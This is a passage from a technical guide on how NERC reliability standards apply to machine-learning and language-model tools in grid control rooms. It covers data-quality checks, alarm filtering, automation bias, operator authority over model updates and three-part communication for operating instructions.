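| A procedure for the quality of real-time data | IRO-018 R1 | TOP-010 R1 | TOP-010 R2 | High | This calendar year and the last |
| A procedure for the quality of analysis | IRO-018 R2 | TOP-010 R3 | None | Medium | A rolling 30 days |
| A monitor that reports failed alarm processing | IRO-018 R3 | TOP-010 R4 | TOP-010 R4 | Medium | This calendar year and the last |

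In 2008 a NERC task force recommended making five tools mandatory: alarm tools, telemetry systems, state estimation, contingency analysis, and the program that uses breaker positions to work out which equipment is connected. The drafting team declined, and NERC explained in its May 2016 petition to FERC that the team preferred "technology-neutral" standards, which leave each company to decide which tools it needs. A company can therefore use a machine-learning tool in its assessments without asking NERC, but it gets no guidance on how to test one.

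In comments to NERC, Southern Company doubted that the standards were needed. It argued that certification already covers an organisation's ability to maintain an accurate network model and the associated telemetry, so this ability did not need ongoing assessment. That argument is much weaker for a machine-learning model that its supplier retrains every month.

NERC proposed a Medium risk factor for every requirement. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) directed NERC to raise the data requirements to High, because it would be "incongruous" to rate monitoring and assessment as High and the accuracy of the underlying data as Medium. The order left analysis quality at Medium, although a bad calculation can make an assessment wrong as easily as a bad reading can. NERC submitted the versions with the higher rating that November, marked with the suffix "(i)".

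These still appear to be the current versions. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, the Regional Entity for the ERCOT area, lists NERC's recently posted projects and the standards due to take effect as of 27 August, with no replacement for TOP-010 or IRO-018.

### Bad readings

A data procedure needs criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, a way to show that quality to the System Operator, and actions to take with the data supplier when a problem affects the assessment. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists data problems such as values outside a set range, values that have not updated in time, and values typed in to override the meter. It suggests showing them with colour codes or flags.

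Suppose the meter on a line freezes at 610 megawatts. If the company's age limit for data is 60 seconds, the EMS marks the value as stale after a minute and changes its colour. But the substation equipment may keep resending 610 with a fresh time stamp, so it will pass the age check. Catching this takes another rule, such as flagging any flow that has not changed at all for several minutes, because real flows nearly always vary a little.

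The drafters originally required companies to "resolve" data problems but changed the word to "address", according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016). A company that cannot repair a neighbour's meter can still comply by phoning the neighbour, switching to a meter at the other end of the line, or entering a value by hand and keeping it up to date.

The standard requires the company to show data quality to the operator, but doesn't require it to pass that information to other software. A learned tool that reads the 610 without its stale flag will treat it as a normal measurement. The operator then sees a warning colour on one screen and confident advice on another. The company should feed the flags to the tool and train it on cases with missing or flagged readings.

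### Bad analysis

The procedure for analysis quality has the same three elements. NERC's example criteria include solution tolerances, convergence, mismatches with real-time data, and the share of contingencies that the program analysed. These are easy to apply to conventional tools. If the state estimator doesn't converge, it hasn't produced a valid estimate. If it converges but leaves large residuals, some of the readings or part of the network model are probably wrong. If contingency analysis solves 1,960 of its 2,000 cases, the operator needs to know which 40 it didn't solve.

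The warning may not reach the operator, though. The data requirement specifies an indication "to the System Operator", but the analysis requirement does not specify who must see its indication. NERC's rationale refers to "operating personnel", which it defines to include support staff. A company could arguably comply by alerting only an engineer in another room to a poor solution, and the engineer would then have to tell the operator.

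The severity level is Moderate if the procedure lacks one of the three elements, High if it lacks two, and Severe if it lacks all three or if no procedure is in use. No level applies to criteria that are present but useless.

### A model that always returns an answer

A surrogate returns an answer even for cases that a conventional solver can't solve, so if a company switched to one and kept "the solution converged" as its criterion, the tool would pass every time. The company has to build a separate quality indication, and there are four main candidates.

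| Check | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | Compares today's inputs with those in the training data | Record demand, missing readings, new extremes | Unusual combinations of ordinary values; changes that are not among the inputs |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Gives a margin of error along with each answer | Answers too close to a limit to rely on | Conditions unlike those used to set the margin |
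| Comparison with a physics solver | Solves the same case conventionally and measures the difference | The model's own errors, including in unfamiliar conditions | Bad data that both programs use; anything since the last comparison |
| Drift monitoring | Tracks the average error over days or weeks | Gradual change, such as new solar farms | Sudden change; rare conditions hidden in the average |

A range check on each input can miss a very abnormal situation. Suppose the two identical lines into the city each carry 500 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.95 between them. Readings of 600 and 400 are each only one standard deviation from average. But the difference between the two readings is 200 megawatts, more than six times its usual standard deviation of about 32. Something in the network has changed, or a meter is wrong. The company can catch this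 by checking combinations of inputs, but with thousands of inputs it is hard to decide which combinations matter.

To set a margin of error, engineers can run the model on 1,000 past cases that it did not train on and find the error that 900 of them, or 90%, stay within. Suppose that error is 16 megawatts, and the model estimates that a line rated at 480 megawatts would carry 470 after a failure. The operator then sees a range of 454 to 486, and the display should flag the line because the top of the range exceeds its rating. But the 90% is an average, like the surrogate's overall miss rate, so the margin may hold far less often during a particular outage.

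Comparison with a solver is the strongest check for a tool that estimates flows or voltages, and it fits NERC's examples of criteria best. Its main weakness is the time between comparisons. If the company compares the two at 14:00 and 14:30 and a line trips at 14:03, the model runs unchecked for 27 minutes on a network configuration that may not be in its training data. The company can shorten this gap by also running a comparison whenever a major breaker changes position. A solver can't check a tool that ranks alarms, because no equation determines which alarm matters most.

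Drift monitoring is too slow to protect an operator during a shift. Suppose a new solar farm makes the model read 3 megawatts low on average, and the model's individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. After one day of half-hourly comparisons, the average error is uncertain by about 1.4 megawatts, so the low readings could still be chance. After a week the uncertainty is about 0.5 megawatts and the bias is clear, though in practice this takes somewhat longer because successive errors tend to be similar.

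Forecasts are also hard to score because operators act on them. If the tool predicts low voltage at 15:00 and the operator switches in a capacitor bank at 14:30, the voltage stays normal and the forecast looks wrong. Engineers have to record such actions, then either leave those cases out or recalculate what would have happened without the actions.

A sensible display for the surrogate that screens contingencies would show whether the inputs are familiar, how long ago the last solver comparison ran, and the largest difference it found near a limit. If any of these fails its threshold, the EMS should withdraw the surrogate's results and run the conventional analysis. This would also serve as the procedure's required action. The engineers would need to recalculate the margins and thresholds after every retraining. They should also keep the comparison records for much longer than the standard's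 30 days, because that would barely cover one monthly version.

### Which learned tools the requirement covers

The analysis requirement applies only to analysis "used in" Real-time Assessments. NERC's examples are state estimation, contingency analysis, stability analysis and "other studies". A surrogate that replaces or screens contingency analysis is clearly covered. If the surrogate runs only between conventional half-hourly analyses, the company could argue that the conventional analysis is the assessment and the surrogate is an extra. But operators may well rely on the surrogate for most of each half-hour, so the company would do better to include it in the procedure.

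The analysis requirement applies less clearly to a tool that ranks or summarises alarms. Such a tool supports monitoring, which NERC treats separately from assessment, so on a plain reading the requirement does not cover it. But one auditor has argued that the assessment is the operator's own evaluation. If so, and the operator reads a language model's summary instead of the contingency results, the summary is part of the analysis. The company would then need a criterion for the summary's quality, such as an automatic check that it includes every violation in the results.

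Balancing Authorities have no analysis requirement. A machine-learning tool that divides generation among power plants can therefore be badly wrong without breaching TOP-010, as long as the company has a procedure for the tool's input data. The balancing standards would apply only to the results.

### The alarm monitor

The alarm monitor must notify System Operators when the alarm processor fails. This requirement addresses silent failures like FirstEnergy's in 2003. NERC's examples of monitors are "heartbeat" and "watchdog" programs. In a typical design, the alarm processor updates a counter every few seconds, and a separate program warns the operators if the counter stops.

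Drafters removed "independent" from the requirement, so the monitor may be an application inside the EMS. According to NERC's rationale, it still must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. Having no monitor is a Severe violation, and having one that fails to give notice is a High violation.

A heartbeat shows that the alarm program is running, but not whether a learned filter is making good decisions. Suppose a faulty contact at a substation has caused 40 false breaker alarms in a month, and the filter has learned to hide them. When the breaker really opens, the filter hides that alarm too. The monitor detects no failure, because the processor is working normally and the counter keeps advancing.

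An auditor could argue that wrongly hiding an alarm is also a failure of the alarm processor, since NERC told FERC that the aim was to alert operators when alarming tools "are not performing as intended". But the rationale covers only a stall, and a monitor that could recognise every wrongly hidden alarm would have to be a better filter than the one it was checking. The company can limit the damage with fixed rules, such as preventing the filter from hiding the loss of any BES line or a breach of an operating limit, and always letting operators open the full alarm list.

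### Model updates and the operator's authority

Under R16 and R17 of NERC's TOP-001-6, System Operators' authority over tool maintenance extends to "monitoring and assessment capabilities". This covers more than the analysis requirement in TOP-010, because an alarm ranker is plausibly a monitoring capability even if nobody uses it in an assessment.

Installing a retrained model is maintenance in the ordinary sense, even if the supplier can switch versions without taking the tool down. The operators' authority to approve it has to include authority to refuse it, so only informing them of updates would not be enough. If the update takes the tool out of service, R9 separately requires the company to notify its Reliability Coordinator and the neighbours it knows will be affected. This duty applies to any planned outage, however short, and to unplanned outages once they have lasted 30 minutes.

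Suppose that at 12:40 on a 39°C July day, the supplier of the city utility's surrogate asks to install version 8 at 13:00. Installation will take 15 minutes, and if something went wrong, going back to version 7 would take another 40 minutes. The city is importing 1,120 megawatts, its limit is 1,200, and the operator expects imports to reach 1,180 by 17:30. The supplier has a good reason to hurry, since version 7 underestimates flows by about 15 megawatts on very hot days and version 8 corrects this.

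The operator refuses version 8 because nobody on the shift has been briefed on it, and a failed installation could leave the desk without the tool as demand climbs. But version 7 has a known fault that appears on days like this, so the operator has the surrogate flag flows 20 megawatts earlier than usual and runs the full conventional analysis every 10 minutes instead of every 30. If the fault had been worse, the operator could have stopped using version 7 and relied on the conventional analysis alone.

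The operator reschedules the update for 04:00 on Saturday, notifies the Reliability Coordinator and logs the version numbers, the reason for refusing and the temporary settings. By Saturday the utility should also have test results comparing the two versions on past hot days, because an operator at the control desk can judge whether 13:00 is a bad time for the update but not whether version 8 is a better model.

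None of this works if the model runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier can replace it without asking. The utility might have a written procedure giving operators the authority to approve updates, which is the kind of evidence NERC suggests for R16, but the supplier could still switch to version 8 at 13:00 without their approval. For operators to control updates in practice, the utility needs a contract that forbids unapproved changes and a technical lock that keeps version 7 running until an operator at the desk releases the new one.

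## Working with a learned tool's advice: alarms, workload and trust

Suppliers mostly sell learned tools to control rooms as a way to handle information overload, and alarms are the oldest example of that problem. TOP-010 requires a monitor that alerts operators when alarm processing has failed, but it does not limit how many alarms one desk may receive.

### How many alarms a desk gets

Complaints about excessive alarms began long before machine learning reached the control room. *Survey on excessive alarms* (Prince, Wollenberg and Bertoignolli, 1989) reported that most respondents to an IEEE survey thought their operators had too many alarms to deal with, particularly in emergencies.

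Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017) published alarm counts from one switching desk at FirstEnergy, the utility whose alarms failed in 2003, in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*. The desk received 275,565 alarms in 181 days. The paper gives the average as 786 a day, but the total divided by the number of days is about 1,520. The lower figure may leave out messages that a condition has returned to normal, which made up almost half of all alarms. Both figures are far above the international targets used in the paper, under which 150 a day is acceptable and 300 is the most an operator can manage. On the worst day the desk received 6,467 alarms, an average of one every 13 seconds.

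Refineries and chemical plants have measured their alarm rates for longer. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* collected several figures that are useful for comparison, including guidelines from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA).

| | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA's goal | Under 1 |
| EEMUA's "manageable" rate | 2 |
| Average over 37 process-industry consoles | 2.3 |
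| Rate that EEMUA considers likely to be excessive | 5 |
| FirstEnergy desk, from the stated daily average | 5.5 |
| FirstEnergy desk, from the six-month total | 10.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FirstEnergy, because a transmission alarm list also includes status messages and notices meant for equipment staff. The process industry also struggles to meet its own guideline. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that only about a third of the 37 consoles met the goal of under one alarm per ten minutes.

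Average alarm rates hide the worst periods. Bhatt and colleagues defined an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes, and by that definition the FirstEnergy desk was in flood 26.3% of the time, or more than six hours a day. In Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, a flood is defined as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and lasting until a ten-minute interval brings fewer than five. If four successive intervals brought 14, 7, 6 and 3 alarms, one interval would be in flood under the first definition and three under the second. A supplier that promises to halve the time a desk spends in flood should therefore say which definition it uses.

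The FirstEnergy figures don't show what the network was doing during the alarm floods, so faulty equipment may have caused some of them on a calm day. Real disturbances also cause alarm floods. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, reports that hundreds of alarms often arrive in the first several minutes after a nuclear plant trips.

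FirstEnergy could have removed much of this alarm load without a learned tool. A single device at one substation and a single transformer alarm together produced about a fifth of the total. Bhatt and colleagues suggested showing alarms that need action in one window and status information in another, and sending the rest straight to equipment staff. None of these changes requires a new EMS. A utility that trains a model on an uncleaned alarm list spends part of its money teaching the model to ignore one faulty device.

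### What a fast stream of alarms does to people

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* tested people on control-room displays at several alarm rates. Some participants saw a chronological list and others saw alarms grouped by category. The researchers measured how quickly participants acknowledged and responded to alarms, and how accurately. Results at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from those at every other rate, and at that rate the type of display also mattered. The researchers recommended the grouped display and no more than one alarm a minute, the rate that Bhatt and colleagues treat as the start of an alarm flood.

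An alarm filter changes both the share of alarms that are relevant and the pace at which alarms appear. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. tested these two effects separately. Participants had to find target alarms, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, while a new alarm appeared every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The pace affected how well participants detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. Stanton et al. also reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and found them less successful than their designers had expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information.

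On this evidence, a learned filter that hides unimportant alarms would help mainly by giving operators fewer items to handle in a given time. Grouping related alarms does the same without hiding any. If 20 alarms arrive in ten minutes, the operator has 30 seconds for each. If a tool groups them into four events, the operator has two and a half minutes for each event and can still open the individual alarms. But a wrong grouping can list a second, unrelated fault under the first, so operators need a way to see which alarms fit their group badly.

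### Which tools North American control rooms use

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT has built two forecasting tools into a web platform that its staff use to analyse real-time operations and the market. One predicts how much energy the system's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, customers that can change their consumption at short notice. Both update hourly and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and week. The main forecast averages several models, and a separate neural network covers some extreme weather. Staff can judge fairly easily whether to trust a forecast of this kind, because the true value is known within hours.

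The most ambitious project is at CAISO, the Californian grid operator and now also the Reliability Coordinator for much of the West. Its staff review requests to take generators and lines out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive every day and take analysts about 40 hours to review. CAISO's supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), built a group of language-model programs, or agents, for the work. One writes a nightly report that flags unusual requests, another answers questions about operating procedures with citations, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. The nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and the human reviewers keep final authority.

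Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so these are a supplier's figures, although he was reporting on a talk by a CAISO engineer. He calls the system live in production. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* called it a pilot, as did *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO. Both descriptions could be right if the pilot went into production in 2026. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* described a plan to test each agent separately, then in parallel, before integrating them step by step into the outage software. Time saved is also a weak measure of a review, and nobody has published how many bad outage requests reviewers caught with and without the tool.

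PJM has been unusually open about projects it dropped. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbours very well at some interfaces, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to maintain the model. Another tool could show a storm crossing an area as a trail of anomalies in the load data, but the anomalies gave no guidance on what to do, and PJM stopped that project too. A third tool picked out maintenance tickets that involved energizing new equipment, but it needed different text preparation for each company's tickets, and PJM left that critical decision to people.

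PJM has also tested a chatbot that searches its manuals, and found it imperfect but promising. Looking up procedures is a sensible first use because operators can check each answer against the cited passage, though this safeguard works only if they keep checking.

EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) demonstrated aLLarMa, which lets users ask questions about alarm and network data in plain English, such as which alarms keep switching on and off. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions. It presents the program as a public demonstration and does not report any control room using it. EPRI says that keeping the operational data separate from the language model eliminates hallucinations, which are facts the model invents. Separation can prevent the model from altering the data, but a summary can still leave out an important alarm. An optional expert mode gives experienced operators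 shorter explanations without the context, which saves time but leaves them less to check the answer against.

| Function | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting batteries and large loads | ERCOT | In use by August 2025 |
| Reviewing planned outages | CAISO | In production according to its supplier; a pilot in CAISO's own accounts |
| Finding passages in procedures | CAISO and PJM | In production at CAISO according to its supplier; a pilot at PJM in 2024 |
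| Questioning and sorting alarms | EPRI | Public demonstration |
| Detecting errors in market prices | ERCOT | In development in August 2025 |
| Proposing which customers to disconnect | PJM | Tested in research; operators would have to verify each plan |
| Recommending actions in real time with a language model | ERCOT | A possibility it has described |

Announcements can make the field look more advanced than this. Air Space Intelligence (2026), a software company, announced decision support for grid planning and operations at National Grid, a utility in New York and Massachusetts. The first uses are siting small generators and batteries, planning for extreme weather, and mapping outages. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, several of them on grid operations, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. These grants fund research, and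 none has yet given operators a tool to use.

### What people do with advice

Most of the evidence on automated advice comes from aviation and process-control simulators, where researchers can deliberately make the advice wrong and record how people respond. Very little comes from grid operators. In one early trial, researchers measured the trust and workload of a single expert who used a neural-network recommender in a simulated contingency analysis.

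In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. Missing an event in this way is an omission error. Students also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed the correct information and the students had been told in training to rely on them.

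Professionals make the same mistakes as the students, though an aid in a laboratory fails more often than a good commercial tool would. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulator. Holding some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but the pilots who already felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so an operator's account of why they accepted a recommendation is poor evidence that they checked it.

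*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This limits what a company can expect from a training course under PER-005. Practice with planted errors may still show who is prone to automation bias and which errors are hardest to see.

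Relying on a tool can also leave people slow to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system and varied how much of the deciding the system did. After the system failed, people with lower situational awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had stayed more involved in the decisions kept more of their awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mostly to people watching instead of working the problem out.

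*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids of increasing automation with manual work in a simulated control task. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but the most automated one made it harder for people to return to manual control. At all three levels of automation, some participants followed the aid when it was wrong. Some looked at the contradicting information but did not take it in, so a log that an operator opened the right display is not proof that the operator took in what was on it.

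*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation generally helped with routine work and reduced workload, but made people worse at handling automation failures. This harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

For the city utility's switching adviser, this favours a display that shows the overload and the predicted effect of three or four actions, and lets the operator choose. It will save less time than a single recommendation with an accept button. In an emergency the single recommendation may still be better, because an operator with 15 minutes left on an IROL may not have time to compare four plans.

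Even a conscientious operator would come to approve recommendations out of habit. If the tool is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an operator sees 20 per shift, the operator meets a bad one about every tenth shift and approves roughly 200 that turn out well in between. Checking a recommendation takes a minute or so and nearly always confirms it, so skipping the check looks like good time management. A more accurate tool makes the problem worse, because at one error in 2,000 the operator would go 100 shifts between bad recommendations.

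Khuhro reports that someone at the panel asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The answers were to compare the model with classical methods, validate it separately for each area, and keep a person as a second line of defence. The first two are sound. The third depends on a person noticing something that the tool did not flag, which the students with an aid failed to do two times in five.

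Another problem may arise when only some control rooms have a tool. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which the performance of the whole grid declined as more operators acquired AI, partly because those without it struggled to respond to their neighbours' unexpected actions. The simulations had no human participants, so they justify little more than telling neighbours about a new tool.

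### NERC's advice, and what has appeared since

NERC's November 2024 white paper on real-time operations included a survey of the industry's use of artificial intelligence. The paper argued that the operator should have the final input on decisions and warned against keeping a human in the loop "in name only". It is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it.

The warning deserves more attention than the position, because an operator who clicks "accept" on every recommendation during an alarm flood still has the final input. The company would have records of a certified person at the desk and a logged approval for each action. Under the requirements described so far, it would not have to show that the operator could realistically have rejected a recommendation.

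The paper covers only narrow AI, meaning software made for a particular task, such as forecasting load. It is less useful for understanding a system like CAISO's, in which several language-model agents share information, answer free-form questions and select what to show a reviewer. CAISO's pilot began in 2025, after the paper came out.

EPRI has since started SAFERai.power, which aims to give utilities and their suppliers a common way to assess an AI system before they use it in operations. According to T&D World, it will produce a risk framework, templates in which both the supplier and the utility document a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will cover failure modes, levels of autonomy and tiers of use, so a chatbot that answers questions about manuals should face a lighter assessment than a tool that proposes switching. The more than 25 founding members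 include NERC, PJM, MISO, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

Participation does not bind NERC or its auditors to accept the results. A template completed by both parties could still save a utility a lot of argument, because the utility would have evidence of testing that it did not write alone. The announced outputs mostly concern the AI system itself. Unless the toolkit also measures what operators do with a tool's advice, the tool could pass every test and operators could still approve its advice without checking it.

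### Checking whether approval is real

A utility can measure this itself if it keeps the right records. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". To judge an approval, the city utility would also have to record when the recommendation appeared, which supporting displays the operator opened, and when and how the operator responded.

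The easiest figure to calculate is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators refuse or change. It means little alone, because a low rate could come from excellent advice or from operators who have stopped reading it. Suppose the adviser makes 500 recommendations in three months, and engineers later replay them all and find 20 unsound.

| | Sound advice | Unsound advice | Total |
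|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted | 464 | 16 | 480 |
| Operator refused | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

Operators caught only 4 of the 20 unsound recommendations and refused 16 sound ones. The override rate doesn't show this, because operators refused 4% of the advice, the same share that was unsound. The useful figure is the share of unsound advice that operators refuse, which is 20% here and can't be known without the replay. Engineers should do the replay before seeing the operator's decision, because they may otherwise be inclined to agree with it.

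A very short time spent on a recommendation is easier to interpret than a long one. If it takes at least 40 seconds to open the contingency analysis and read the result of a proposed switching action, an operator who approves in six seconds did not check that result then. There may be a good reason, such as having studied the same overload ten minutes earlier. The utility can learn very little from a long time, since the operator may have been on the telephone. It should therefore count the very fast approvals and pay little attention to the average.

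The CAISO figures, about 40 hours of analysis for some 700 new requests a day, give a rough baseline of just under three and a half minutes per request. If a tool reduced that to 20 seconds, it might have removed clerical work, or the reviewers might have stopped reviewing, and the time alone would not show which.

The utility should also compare approval times during alarm floods with those on quiet shifts. If the typical time falls from 50 seconds to five during a flood, the advisory tool is working much like a closed-loop one just when the network may be in trouble. The utility could then set the tool to hold back minor recommendations during a flood, or require a second operator to check the important ones.

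Seeded errors are the strongest check on whether operators catch bad advice, because the utility knows which advice is wrong. The test can run in a simulator, but operators there expect trouble. To test them on shift, the utility could occasionally show a false recommendation on the live screen, with software that blocks the action if the operator accepts it and then reveals the test. The false recommendation must never alter the measurements in the energy management system (EMS), and the shift supervisor needs to know about the test and be able to cancel it. The test should not run when the network is close to a limit or the operator faces a flood of alarms, so it cannot show how operators behave in the conditions that matter most.

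Even if operators catch 20 seeded errors out of 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. They would have to catch about 60 without a miss to bring that limit down to 5%. Seeding also changes the miss rate itself, because operators who know that one recommendation in 50 is a test will read more carefully than they would if errors came once in 2,000. This extra care mostly benefits the utility, as long as it keeps running the tests and does not quote the results as the miss rate for a tool used without them.

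The utility should not use the scores to discipline individuals. An operator who worries about missing a seeded error can protect their record by rejecting any advice that looks slightly unusual, and may then reject a remedy that the network needs.

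## Giving orders: Operating Instructions and three-part communication

An operator who finds an overload often cannot fix it from the control desk, because another company owns the equipment that could relieve it. The operator then has to order a power plant, a local utility or another control room to act. The standards TOP-001-6 and IRO-001-4 set out who must obey such an order, and COM-002-4 sets out how the people giving and receiving it must speak to each other.

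### Who must obey whom

TOP-001-6 gives Transmission Operators (R1) and Balancing Authorities (R2) a choice between acting themselves and issuing Operating Instructions. Reliability Coordinators have the same choice, and the severity table in NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* rates any failure to act as Severe. Generator Operators, which run power plants, and Distribution Providers, which run the local wires that deliver power to customers, must also comply with Operating Instructions.

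| Who gives the order | Who must comply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability Coordinator | Transmission Operators, Balancing Authorities, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers | IRO-001-4 R2 |
| Transmission Operator | Balancing Authorities, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers | TOP-001-6 R3 |
| Balancing Authority | Transmission Operators, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers | TOP-001-6 R5 |

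No requirement in the table obliges one Transmission Operator to obey another. Under R7, a Transmission Operator must help a neighbour that asks, if it can, but only once the neighbour has implemented its own comparable emergency procedures. ITC, a transmission company, asked FERC whether one Transmission Operator could issue an Operating Instruction to another. FERC replied in its 2015 order approving COM-002-4 that the question fell under the TOP and IRO standards.

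The recipient of an Operating Instruction may refuse it only if it is physically impossible to carry out or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A plant could refuse to run a unit above its rated output, and a local utility could refuse to energise a line while a crew is working on it. Under NERC's measures for TOP-001-6, whoever refuses must be able to show an auditor a copy of the requirement that the order would have violated. Recipients cannot refuse an order because of its cost or because they believe it is a mistake. A plant operator who suspects that the control room is relying on bad software can question the order, but has to follow it if the control room insists.

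R4 and R6 set no deadline for a recipient to report that it cannot comply. If an operator has 30 minutes to clear an IROL violation, a plant that reports a stuck valve after 20 minutes has arguably met the requirement, but the operator then has only ten minutes to find another plant.

NERC once proposed a narrower duty, under which only emergency orders, called "Reliability Directives", would have been binding. FERC objected that directives should be mandatory at all times, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard IRO-001-4* (2019), and NERC replaced the term with "Operating Instruction". FERC reasoned that operators may not recognise that normal conditions have become an emergency until the damage is done, as happened to FirstEnergy in 2003.

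### What counts as an order

The Glossary defines an Operating Instruction as "a command by operating personnel" who are responsible for running the interconnected BES in real time. The command must be "to change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of some part of the BES, so telling a plant to hold its output steady counts, as does telling it to change. A Distribution Provider that owns no BES equipment can also receive an Operating Instruction. NERC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2013), which covers an earlier draft, gives the example of an order to switch customers from one supply point to another to relieve an overloaded BES line.

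The definition of an Operating Instruction excludes discussion of general information and of possible options. A call from a plant warning that a generator is about to trip because of a leaking tube conveys information, not a command, according to NERC's *Project 2007-02 Posting 8 Frequently Asked Questions Guide* (2014). An operator who says "we could raise Unit 2 or open the north tie" has not ordered either action.

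Operators often discuss options and give orders in the same conversation. "Can you give me 50 more on Unit 2?" is probably a command when it comes from a control room, but the plant operator could reasonably take it as a question. One participant in a NERC webinar argued that receivers would have to keep interpreting what they heard, and asked whether issuers could be required to label their commands. The drafting team answered, in NERC's *Project 2007-02*, only that a receiver must repeat back anything that meets the definition of an Operating Instruction and that the issuer must make sure this happens. A company can avoid the ambiguity by requiring a fixed opening phrase for commands in its own protocols.

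### The communication protocols

The drafting team for COM-002-4 needed eight rounds of comment and ballot to agree on it, according to NERC's petition to FERC.

Under NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, the text of the standard, each Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority and Transmission Operator must write protocols for its operating personnel. The core is three-part communication for spoken orders from one person to another:

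- the issuer gives the order
- the receiver repeats it, though not necessarily word for word
- the issuer confirms the repetition, or gives the order again if it was wrong

If the receiver does not answer or does not understand, the issuer must take an "alternative action", such as redialling, calling another contact or using a different generator. The protocols must also require English unless the parties agree otherwise, specify when an order has to include a time, and set the names of equipment at the boundary between companies.

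Three-part communication is impractical for a message that goes to many parties at once, which the standard calls a "burst". The issuer only has to confirm that at least one receiver got it. If a control room sends an order to twelve plants and one acknowledges it, the control room has complied, even if the message never reached the other eleven. If every plant's response matters, the company should ask all twelve to acknowledge the order.

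Operators must have initial training on the protocols before they issue an order, and plant and distribution staff must have training before they receive a spoken one. At least once every 12 calendar months, the company must assess whether its operators follow the protocols and whether the protocols work. NERC suggests listening to a random sample of calls. The 90-day minimum for keeping voice recordings applies here too, so a company that leaves the whole assessment until December may have no recordings from before September.

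The penalties depend on whether the order came during an Emergency. The Glossary defines an Emergency as an abnormal condition that requires automatic or immediate manual action to prevent or limit equipment failures that could harm the BES.

| Lapse | Outside an Emergency | During an Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Either side skips its part of a spoken order | Not a violation by itself | Moderate, or Severe if instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading results |
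| Nobody confirms a burst message | Not a violation by itself | Moderate, or Severe on the same condition |
| An untrained person issues or receives an order | High | Severe |

NERC and FERC call the treatment of Emergencies "zero tolerance" because a single lapse is a violation, however good the company's record. If a plant's operator carries out an emergency order perfectly but does not repeat it back, that is still a violation. The rule applies even if nobody has declared an Emergency, so operators can be in one without knowing it. The company is therefore safest if its operators use the same routine on every call.

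### Two calls to a power plant

Suppose imports into the city reach 1,230 megawatts at 14:00, against an IROL of 1,200 with a Tv of 30 minutes. A plant inside the city is running its Unit 2 at 200 megawatts. Every extra megawatt it produces reduces imports by one.

At 14:04 the transmission operator calls the plant, gives their name and desk, and says, "At 14:05, raise Unit 2 by 50 megawatts, to 250." The plant operator answers, "Raising Unit 2 by 50, to 250, at 14:05." The transmission operator says, "That is correct," and both log the call. Imports fall to 1,180 as the unit ramps up.

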